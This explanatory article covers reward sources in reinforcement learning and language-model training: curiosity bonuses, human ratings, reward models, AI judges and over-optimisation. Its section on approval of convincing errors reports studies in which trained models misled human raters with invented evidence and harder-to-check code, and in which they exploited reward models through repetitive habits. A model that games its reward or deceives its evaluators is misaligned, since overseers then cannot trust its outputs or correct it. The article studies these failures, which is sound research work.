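# Intrinsic and externally supplied reward in learning systems: what self-generated reward can and cannot add to human feedback

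## What makes a reward intrinsic or externally supplied?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system tries something, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Engineers train game-playing programs and robots this way and, since 2022, large language models, the AI systems that write text. The reward can come from outside the learner, for instance from a person who rates its work, or from the learner itself, for instance from how badly it predicted what happened next. Psychologists had long made a similar distinction between working for a prize and doing something for its own sake, and computer scientists borrowed their terms, which has caused a fair amount of confusion.

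### The learning loop

In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2012) describes the standard reinforcement learning arrangement. At each time step, the learner observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The action changes the environment, and a component called the critic turns the result into a reward. The learner's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A policy can be a table that pairs each state with an action, but in most modern systems it is a neural network.

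The learner does not aim at the next reward alone. It adjusts its policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones usually counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward on the next step, R₂ the reward on the step after, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the next step counts in full, while the same reward on the tenth step counts for about 0.39. Because the learner maximises return, it can accept a loss now for a larger gain later.

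Learning stalls when rewards are rare. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player scores only on finding an object or reaching the exit of a room. A learner that starts by pressing buttons at random almost never gets that far, and without any reward it has nothing to learn from. The main remedy is to add a bonus that the learner generates for itself, such as a reward for reaching unfamiliar places:

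total reward = external reward + weight × self-generated reward

Even a small weight can make the total bonus exceed the task reward. At a weight of 0.01, a bonus of 1 on each of 1,000 steps adds up to 10 before discounting, ten times a single task reward of 1.

When intrinsic and external rewards are summed, the learning algorithm receives only the total. Barto stresses that the same learning process runs whatever the source of the reward, so any difference between them must lie in how the reward is produced.

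### From monkeys to machines

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the phrase "intrinsically motivated" to a 1950 paper by the psychologist Harry Harlow. Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles with no outside reward. This was hard to explain under the two leading theories of the day. B. F. Skinner held that rewards such as food or money motivate all behaviour, and Clark Hull traced all behaviour to bodily drives such as hunger.

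Computer scientists usually take their definitions from *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (Ryan and Deci, 2000). Intrinsic motivation means doing an activity for its inherent satisfactions. Extrinsic motivation means doing it to reach some separable outcome, such as getting a good grade or avoiding punishment. Experimenters measure intrinsic motivation by telling people that the task is over, leaving them alone with it and a few distractions, and timing how long they spend on it.

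Ryan and Deci also report a meta-analysis in which almost every kind of expected, tangible reward for performing a task made people less inclined to do it for its own sake. The machine version has no such effect built in. In the sum above, a larger external reward does not change the formula for the bonus, though it can draw the learner's effort away from what earns the bonus.

The idea entered reinforcement learning as "curiosity," which Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, described as the desire to improve a predictor of how the environment reacts. An earlier design had rewarded the controller whenever the predictor was wrong. The 1991 system instead rewarded changes in the predictor's reliability and added this bonus to any external reward. As the predictor learns a situation, the bonus disappears and the controller moves on to other situations. Barto and two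 colleagues used the term "intrinsic reward" in 2004 for rewards that produce something like intrinsic motivation in a machine, and Schmidhuber (2010) later applied it to the curiosity systems of 1990 and 1991.

Some roboticists have used "intrinsic" as a synonym for "internal". In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan object to this, using the example of a child doing maths homework. A child who works to avoid punishment by their parents has an external, extrinsic motive. A child who works to get a dream job years later has an internal motive, but it is still extrinsic because the homework is a means to something else. Only a child who does the homework because they enjoy maths is intrinsically motivated.

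Oudeyer and Kaplan's own definition draws on the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. An activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing pieces of information, whatever they happen to be about. A drive to find surprising situations qualifies. A drive to find food does not, because it depends on what the signal means for the body. They sort the possible machine versions into three types:

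- **Knowledge-based** rewards compare what the learner predicted with what happened.
- **Competence-based** rewards compare a goal that the learner set itself with how close it came.
- **Morphological** rewards measure relations among the learner's sensory and motor signals at the moment, with no use of anything it has learned.

### The trouble with location

The homework case shows that an internal motive need not be intrinsic. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) raise the more basic objection that animals have no external reward at all. An animal's dopamine system produces the reward signal for food, and the strength of that signal depends on how hungry the animal is. Curiosity depends on the outside world as much as food reward does, since Harlow's monkeys needed puzzles to be curious about. If every reward signal arises inside the animal, where it arises cannot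 distinguish intrinsic from external reward.

The textbook diagram, in which reward comes from the environment, holds up against this objection only if "environment" is read in an odd way. Barto reads it that way, treating the learner as a component within the animal or robot, so that its environment includes much of the body and nervous system around it.

A reward could also be called intrinsic if the animal has learned to value it, as people learn to value money because it so often precedes things that are already rewarding. Singh and colleagues reject this definition too. Infants explore soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. Exploration also stays rewarding without further pairing with food, whereas a learned reward fades unless something renews the link. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution made exploring rewarding, as it did eating, and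 that the two differ only in how directly they serve reproduction. They therefore see intrinsic and extrinsic reward as the ends of a continuum, a view they support with computer searches for the best internal reward.

The objection rules out location as a way to tell intrinsic from externally supplied reward, but a surprise bonus and a rater's thumbs-up may still differ in kind. People who study machines also have an advantage over those who study animals, because somebody wrote the machine's reward function and anyone with the code can see what goes into it.

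### Three questions to ask instead

What does the reward depend on? Who chose the rule that produces it? And does the signal change as the learner changes?

A rater's score depends on the work and the rater, whereas a surprise bonus depends on what the learner already expects, so two learners in the same room can earn different bonuses for the same step. This dependence on the learner's own state is probably the closest machine equivalent of "intrinsic", and it gives us workable definitions. Reward is externally supplied if something other than the learner's own state determines it, and self-generated if it comes from the learner's own states or judgements.

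A reward signal changes with the learner if the same action in the same situation, or the same answer to the same prompt, would earn a different reward after another week of training. The reward for a correct sum stays the same, while the reward for visiting an unfamiliar room changes as the room becomes familiar. Aubret and colleagues define extrinsic reward as a static function that does not depend on the agent's earlier experience. Kaplan and Oudeyer describe the opposite case in *Intrinsically motivated machines*, where robots are drawn to "progress niches", situations in which their predictions are currently improving. A niche disappears once the robot has mastered it, even though the environment is the same.

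A reward that comes from the learner's own signals usually changes as the learner learns, but not always. A morphological reward comes from the robot's own signals yet stays the same however much the robot learns.

A learner can generate its own reward without choosing the rule that determines it. Schmidhuber's controller generated its own curiosity reward using a formula that Schmidhuber wrote. In nearly all self-generated rewards, the learner's state sets the amount, but a designer decided that this state should count. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a set of notes that follows the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, places anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily outside the agent, and this always includes the computation of reward. A model that simply names its own reward violates that boundary, and this is the only case in which a self-generated reward is also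 close to self-chosen.

### How a language model learns from preferences

Language models fit the same loop, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the policy is the model. The reward typically comes only at the end of the response, and γ is commonly 1.

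For most of what people want from a chatbot there is no formula for a good answer, so developers collect paired comparisons. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised for ranking things from pairwise contests:

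probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every answer's score for a given prompt would not change the probabilities. A reward model can therefore rank answers without indicating whether the best of them is good.

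The language model then trains against these scores, with a restraint. The reward model has seen a limited range of text and can be badly wrong outside it, so developers charge the policy for drifting away from its starting point. Training maximises the average, over prompts x and sampled answers y, of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to the answer and π₀(y|x) is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, and β sets the price of drifting. If training could find the exact optimum, each answer would end up with a probability proportional to

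π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

At β = 0.5, a reward one point higher than a rival's multiplies an answer's odds against that rival by e², or about 7.4. The starting model's probabilities still weight the result, so an answer with zero probability under that model stays at zero whatever its reward.

That leaves the update itself. Yang and colleagues name two methods that dominate current practice, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). PPO trains an extra network to estimate how much return to expect, then reinforces whatever does better than the estimate. GRPO does without that network. It draws a group of answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and computes for each answer i

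advantage of i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those in answers with a negative advantage, while limiting how far a single update can go. Suppose the model gives eight answers to a maths problem, and an automatic checker scores the two correct ones 1 and the others 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

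The checker in this example supplies verifiable reward, which needs no reward model. Developers can also have another language model, called an AI judge, score the answers. Or they can take the score from the model being trained, using its confidence, its grading of its own work, or a number it picks freely.

### Sorting the rewards

| Reward | What it depends on | Who chose the rule | Does the same behaviour earn a different reward as the learner changes? |
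|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | The learner's predictions or memory, set against what it meets | Designers | Yes; it usually fades with familiarity |
| Confidence | The model's own probabilities, or agreement among its sampled answers | Designers | Yes; it tends to rise as the model settles on fewer answers |
| Self-judged | The answer, and the verdict of the model in training | Designers write the criteria, the model applies them | Yes; the grader changes with every update |
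| Self-set | Whatever number the model produces | Designers agree to accept the number, the model does the rest | Yes, without any fixed limit |
| AI judge | The answer, and a separate model with its instructions | Designers | No, until designers replace the judge |
| Reward model | The answer, and a network fitted to earlier comparisons | Annotators through their choices, designers through the fitting | No, until designers retrain it |
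| Human rating | The answer, and the rater | Designers' guidelines and the rater's own judgement | Not directly, though raters vary and can change their minds |
| Verifiable | The answer, and a known solution, test suite or proof checker | Whoever wrote the check | No |

The rewards in the upper four rows are self-generated, and those in the lower four are externally supplied. A reward from a person, an AI judge or a reward model counts as external even if it is wrong.

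Several methods in current use are hard to classify, and majority voting is the one most likely to be mistaken for verifiable reward. In the procedure described by He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, the model answers a question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and each attempt scores 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it does not. If five attempts out of eight give 42 and the true answer is 17, the five wrong attempts each score 1. The label comes from the model's own samples and can change as the model changes, so this is confidence reward. He and colleagues also class it as intrinsic.

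Their classification differs from the table's on self-verification, in which the model checks its own candidate answers. They count this as external because the reward depends on the gap between how hard an answer is to find and how hard it is to check, not on how sure the model is. That difference may matter a lot for whether training works. But if the model being trained does the checking, every update to the policy also changes the checker, which makes the reward self-judged. If a separate program does the checking, the reward is verifiable.

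Reward from an earlier version of the learner is harder to classify. Yang and colleagues mention a method in which an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy) of the model in training labels the preferences. This judge comes from the learner's own past, but it stays fixed while the learner changes, so during that round of training it behaves like any other AI judge. If developers keep replacing it with the latest checkpoint, the method becomes closer to self-judged reward. Developers can also update an ordinary reward model as the learner changes by retraining it on the learner's newest answers, but each retraining adds new human choices.

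Other rewards are partly intrinsic and partly external. He et al. describe systems that learn from ordinary unlabelled text. Some of these systems reward the model for predicting the next token correctly. This reward is external because the text determines the correct answer. In one variant, the model first writes out its reasoning and is rewarded according to how much the reasoning improved its prediction. The text still supplies the target, but the size of the reward depends on the model's own probabilities with and without the reasoning.

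Even training on human preferences has a self-generated part. The KL penalty is calculated from the policy's own probabilities, under a rule that designers chose, and it changes with every update. By the definitions above, it counts as a self-generated reward with a negative sign, although it is meant to limit how far the model changes. The group average in GRPO also changes with the learner, because it is calculated from the scores of the learner's latest answers. But it affects only how strongly each answer counts in the update, not the score the checker gives that answer.

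## How reliable is reward from people, AI judges and learned reward models?

Developers penalize a language model for drifting from its starting point because they do not fully trust the reward it is trained on. That reward is usually two steps removed from what they want. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three quantities in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or training on people's preferences: the true quality of an answer, such as whether a program works; the rating that a person with limited time gives it; and the reward model's prediction of that rating, which is the reward the language model receives. Errors can enter at both steps, and the model can learn to exploit either kind.

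### What a human rating is evidence of

For some questions, such as which of two stories a reader prefers, a person's rating is close to final because no checker can show that the reader is wrong. A model's surprise and confidence measure the model itself, so they would not change if people's tastes did. Evidence of that change has to come from people choosing, complaining or leaving. Human feedback carries this information, and a learner cannot produce it by inspecting itself.

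For other questions, raters are guessing at a fact, such as whether a treatment is safe, and can prefer the worse answer. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares the two kinds of judgement in medicine. More than 736 clinicians gave over 376,000 scores on fixed criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy, and made 26,804 blind choices between pairs of answers from 13 language models. The study treats pairwise preference as a poor proxy for clinical safety and examines whether a preference for long answers and a dislike of cautious ones explain this. A reward model trained on such choices may therefore fail to track safety even if every rater is an expert.

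Careful ratings also take a lot of researchers' time. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, and building the test required reliable human judgements. The ratings came from ten researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of them rated the proposals for each of 45 research questions. For every five questions, they worked alone for 90 minutes and then discussed their disagreements in pairs for another hour. This took about 90 hours of researchers' time in total and yielded 92 usable comparisons.

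Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of other researchers only 53% of the time. Discussing the proposals and keeping only judgements held with strong confidence raised agreement to 68%. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal. For the final 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, and they estimate that experts agree with those labels 77% of the time. These steps increased agreement partly by removing comparisons on which people differ, and a policy in training produces many answers that people would disagree about.

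Vague instructions make judgments less reliable. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), an astronomy pilot, human annotators had to decide, among other things, whether a scientific question had been "substantially resolved". Their agreement was 0.17 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The written guidelines had not specified how sceptical annotators should be.

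Random disagreement between raters need not make a reward unreliable. Two raters who choose independently and agree 53% of the time could each be picking the more popular option 62% of the time, and averaging over enough raters would reveal which option that is. Mistakes that raters share are much more harmful, because averaging over more raters does not remove them.

### Approval of convincing errors

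Wen and colleagues tested whether training on approval makes shared mistakes more common. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program. Because both tasks have known solutions, the researchers could compare approval directly with correctness.

They trained two models of about 7 billion parameters with PPO. For the reading task they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare replies from two models. The programming task had too few human ratings, so a program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests available. This rule imitates how people check programs, since raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests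 per program. The reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

Thirty-five experienced readers and ten engineering and computer science students then judged the models' output on 250 questions per task, from before and after training. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

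| Source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

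Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column counts only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it isolates how persuasive the wrong answers were. In the first row, raters of the trained model did worse than if they had chosen between the two answers at random.

The raters' comments suggest how this happened. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and consistent but untrue arguments. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting models deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on the models the raters had judged.

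Raters had only three minutes for a 5,000-token passage and would surely have caught more with more time. The programming reward also only imitated human rating. Neither limitation explains the result in the first row, because that reward model learned from people who had no time limit.

### Pushing too hard on a reward model

In those experiments, approval rose while true quality stayed roughly the same, but true quality can also fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurement of this. To avoid the cost of human labels, the study replaced human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores it called the "gold" reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which were used to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A policy was then trained against one of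 these smaller models, the proxy. Because the gold model could score any answer at almost no cost, the study could track both the proxy score and the gold score throughout.

The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on climbing. To describe the curve they used the distance

d = √KL

where KL is the divergence of the optimised policy from its starting point. They compared two ways of optimising. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model alone, draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, which amounts to a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. The fitted curves for the gold score R, set to zero at the start, were

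best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first and β how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the size of the reward model and on its data. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance, so the decline is gentler.

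These curves were fitted to data rather than derived from theory. However, Gao and colleagues chose the first one using data up to n = 1,000 and found that it still held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, yet over-optimised by about the same amount. The KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping training early would, but did not improve quality at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

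Noise in the proxy cannot account for the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus independent random error, both normally distributed around zero. Then

expected quality = proxy score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If true quality and the proxy's error have equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy score is real, so quality still rises whenever the score does. For quality to fall as the score rises, there must be another cause, such as a set of unusual answers that the proxy misjudges in a consistent direction and that the policy reaches only under strong optimization.

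The gold model was itself a network, and it labelled every pair with perfect consistency. The experiment therefore measures how far a reward model departs from its source of labels, but not how far a rater's judgments depart from the truth, which Wen and colleagues studied. In ordinary RLHF, the rater's errors add to the reward model's.

Direct alignment methods train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, but they still over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the curve describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

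How much would more human data help? In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a gold model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels, and the gain in quality grew roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use. Moving further from the start pays off until K reaches about log M, and after that extra distance adds nothing. Leaving constants aside, 10,000 comparisons give a log M of about 9.2. Doubling that takes 100 million comparisons, and the reward for them is a gain only 41% larger. If this holds for human labels, hiring more raters is a very slow way to make a reward model safe to push on.

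### Rising scores and falling quality in 2026

Most developers now train on verifiable reward where they can, partly because it holds up under much longer optimisation. Tasks such as counselling and writing fiction have no verifiable reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, October 2026) argues that reward models are still useful for such tasks, because preferences can capture qualities that nobody manages to write down as criteria. The paper shows what happens when a preference reward model is the only reward, and tests a partial remedy called Dynalize.

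They trained a model with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps on each of two tasks. One task was to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient, with a reward model fitted to clinical psychologists' preferences. The other was to write short stories, with a reward model fitted to readers' preferences. They tracked the quality of the results with benchmarks that played no part in the reward: MindEval for counselling and EQ-Bench for stories.

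When training used the reward model alone, the reward rose steadily in both tasks, but the benchmark score peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 in counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 in fiction. This happened because the trained model picked up habits, such as opening about 60% of counselling replies with "Okay" and using the word "galactic" in almost every story, regardless of the prompt. Opening a single reply with "Okay" is harmless, and the reward model scores one reply at a time, so its score doesn't fall when the same opening appears everywhere.

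Dynalize adds a second source of reward. Every five steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores, looks for a dubious pattern that the reward model seems to favour, and writes a penalty for it. An AI judge then checks each new answer against the current list. The policy receives

reward-model score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

and a penalty leaves the list once the policy stops triggering it. With this arrangement the final benchmark scores were 3.80 and 60.5, higher than the reward model alone achieved even at its peak. Late in training the reward-model scores were lower than without penalties, at 0.92 against 1.00 for counselling and 10.93 against 12.19 for fiction. The run with the higher reward was the worse one.

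Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the bad habits that Dynalize had found, but the policy still exploited the retrained model. It seems that a fixed list of known faults is not enough, and that a person or an automated system has to keep monitoring the policy's behavior. Both benchmarks rely on AI judges, so the evidence of declining quality comes from another imperfect grader, although the problem with the galactic stories is obvious without a benchmark.

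### Letting a model apply human principles

Dynalize uses AI judges to supplement human preferences. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) uses them to replace all human labels of harmful answers, with the aim of training a model to refuse harmful requests. People wrote a short list of principles, called the constitution, and models did the rest in two phases.

The first phase produces examples for the model to imitate:

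1. A model already trained to be helpful answers a prompt designed to elicit something harmful.
2. The same model receives one of the principles, picked at random, and writes a critique of its answer in that light.
3. It rewrites the answer to meet the critique. Steps 2 and 3 can repeat with other principles.
4. The developers fine-tune a model on the revised answers.

The second phase is reinforcement learning:

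1. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt.
2. A separate feedback model sees both answers and a principle, in the form of a multiple-choice question about which answer fits the principle better. The probabilities it gives to the two options become the label.
3. A reward model learns from these labels, together with human labels for helpfulness.
4. The policy trains against that reward model in the usual way.

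In the first phase, a model critiques its own output, but this produces text to imitate and no reward. In the second phase, the feedback model stays fixed while the policy changes, so the reward is externally supplied under the definitions used here. People still decide what counts as harmful, but they express it once in a few sentences instead of through thousands of individual choices. The feedback model's interpretation of those sentences then determines the judgment in each case.

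Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human labels for harm, at a similar level of helpfulness. Bai and colleagues report over-optimisation here too: models trained for too long became preachy, or told people in most replies to harmful prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

### AI feedback against human feedback

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google ran the most direct comparison of human and AI feedback in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024). RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They trained one policy on human preference labels and another on labels from an off-the-shelf language model, and kept the rest of the procedure the same. They gave the AI judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaged its verdicts, because such judges tend to favour answers in a particular position. Human evaluators then compared the policies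 with each other and with the starting model, which had only been trained to imitate good examples.

| Human evaluators' verdict | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback preferred to starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% |

On a third task, harmless dialogue, evaluators rated 88% of replies harmless after AI feedback, 76% after human feedback and 64% for the starting model. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. They also had the judge score summaries directly during training, without a reward model, and evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time.

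An AI judge did about as well as people for summaries and everyday conversation. People's preferences on these tasks are fairly predictable, and language models have read many examples of both. Success was also measured by human approval, so the result doesn't show whether either policy had learned to be convincing when wrong.

According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a reward model fitted to human labels compresses human values into a single number, while one fitted to AI labels compresses another model's approximation of those values. The second kind therefore inherits the labelling model's blind spots, which the policy can then learn to exploit.

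### Where AI judges fall short

How well an AI judge can substitute for people depends heavily on what it is asked to judge. Current models are good at recognising the more helpful of two replies. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese each compared about 100 pairs of replies and agreed with the AI judge 88 to 93% of the time, excluding ties. Agreement was about as good in Korean and Chinese as in English, though there was only one volunteer per language.

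Research is harder for AI models to judge. On the 92 pairs in the test by Baig and colleagues, the best model tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the expert labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for experts. The other models scored as low as about 41%, which is within the range of chance. Fable 5 scored 48% with little reasoning and 60% with the maximum, but more reasoning did not consistently help the other models.

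General ability did not carry over to this kind of judgement. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues point out that both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

Baig and colleagues traced some of the errors to two biases. Swapping the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared a prompt. Showing each pair in both orders largely cancels the order effect. The other bias consistently favors the proposal that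 better answers the question, so a policy trained on such a judge would learn to echo the prompt.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little and could not search the web. This is a good reason not to treat the labels as the truth about which research is worth doing. The objection matters less for reward, because a judge used in training has to score thousands of answers and will rarely have more time for each one.

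The astronomy pilot gives some reason to doubt that a panel of several models would correct the faults of one. Agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.20 to 0.71 on the kappa scale, and two leading models from different companies reached 0.60, more than three times the agreement among the human annotators. Every pair of models agreed more closely with each other than any model did with any person. The pilot covered only 90 items, and its human labels were too inconsistent to show who was right. But if models share their mistakes to this extent, a unanimous panel is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent judges would be, and an error that a policy exploits in one judge may well be present in all of them.

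## How does curiosity reward work, and when does it reward the wrong thing?

A curiosity reward measures how often the learner has visited a place, how badly it predicted the next event, or how much its actions can change its surroundings. A program can compute this at every step without asking anyone. The reward does not measure the quality of an answer, which raters, reward models and AI judges assess, sometimes wrongly. Designers want it to produce useful exploration, but novelty, surprise and influence are only proxies for that.

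### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on how often the learner has visited a state:

bonus = β / √N

Here N is the number of visits and β sets the scale. With β = 1, the first visit earns a bonus of 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) explain in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* that the formula uses a square root because uncertainty about a state shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus is largest where uncertainty is greatest.

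Plain counting breaks down when the state is an image, because a video game rarely shows exactly the same screen twice. Bellemare and colleagues therefore replaced the count with a "pseudo-count". They used a density model, a program that gives each screen a probability based on the screens so far. If ρ is a screen's probability before the model learns from it and ρ′ its probability just afterwards, the pseudo-count is

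N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Seeing a familiar screen again barely changes the model, so the denominator is small and the pseudo-count is large. If one more sighting raises a screen's probability from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is 1.94 and the bonus is 0.72. If it raises the probability only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is 196 and the bonus is 0.07. A new screen that resembles earlier ones counts as partly visited.

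Bellemare and colleagues checked this on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in line with the true number of crossings. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a learner with the bonus regularly got through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames. Most earlier programs had scored close to zero.

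### Rewarding prediction errors

Another family of bonuses is based on prediction error. The learner trains a forward model to predict the next observation from the current one and the chosen action, and the size of the model's error is the reward.

A lot depends on what the model has to predict. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of a learner watching leaves move in a breeze. No model can predict the exact position of every leaf, so the error in pixels stays high and the learner keeps watching, even though the leaves have no bearing on anything it does. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) tries to strip out such details first:

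1. An encoder network turns each observation s into a short list of numbers, its features φ(s).
2. An inverse model looks at the features of two consecutive observations and guesses which action the learner took between them. Training on this guess teaches the encoder to keep whatever the learner's actions affect, and gives it no reason to keep the leaves.
3. A forward model predicts the next features, φ̂(s′), from the current features and the action.
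4. The learner receives the prediction error as its reward:

bonus = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

The squared double bars mean the sum of squared differences between the predicted and true features, and η scales the bonus. With η = 1, a prediction of (0.5, 0.5) and true features of (0.2, 0.9) give a bonus of half of 0.09 + 0.16, or 0.125.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, changed the prediction problem itself. Random network distillation (RND) starts with a "target" network that has random weights and never trains. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's output f(s) on the observations that the learner meets:

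bonus = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The random outputs mean nothing, but the predictor matches them only on screens similar to those it has trained on, so its error works as a measure of novelty. Suppose the target gives (0.3, −0.7) for a new room and the predictor gives (0.1, −0.2). The bonus is 0.29. After many visits, the prediction might be (0.28, −0.66), and the bonus would be 0.002. No formula gives the rate of this decline, which depends on how the predictor trains, as *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out. This makes the bonus harder to interpret than a count.

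Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction can fail. The model may have seen too few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the model may lack the information or capacity to get it right, or training may have missed the best available fit. Only a lack of examples indicates novelty. RND removes the second and third causes, because the target's output depends only on the current screen and the predictor can represent it.

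### What the game experiments found

*Montezuma's Revenge* became the standard test for these bonuses because random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). Burda and colleagues trained learners on this and five other games with scarce rewards, for about 2 billion frames per run. The table gives the average final scores.

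| Game | RND bonus | No bonus | Forward-model error as bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
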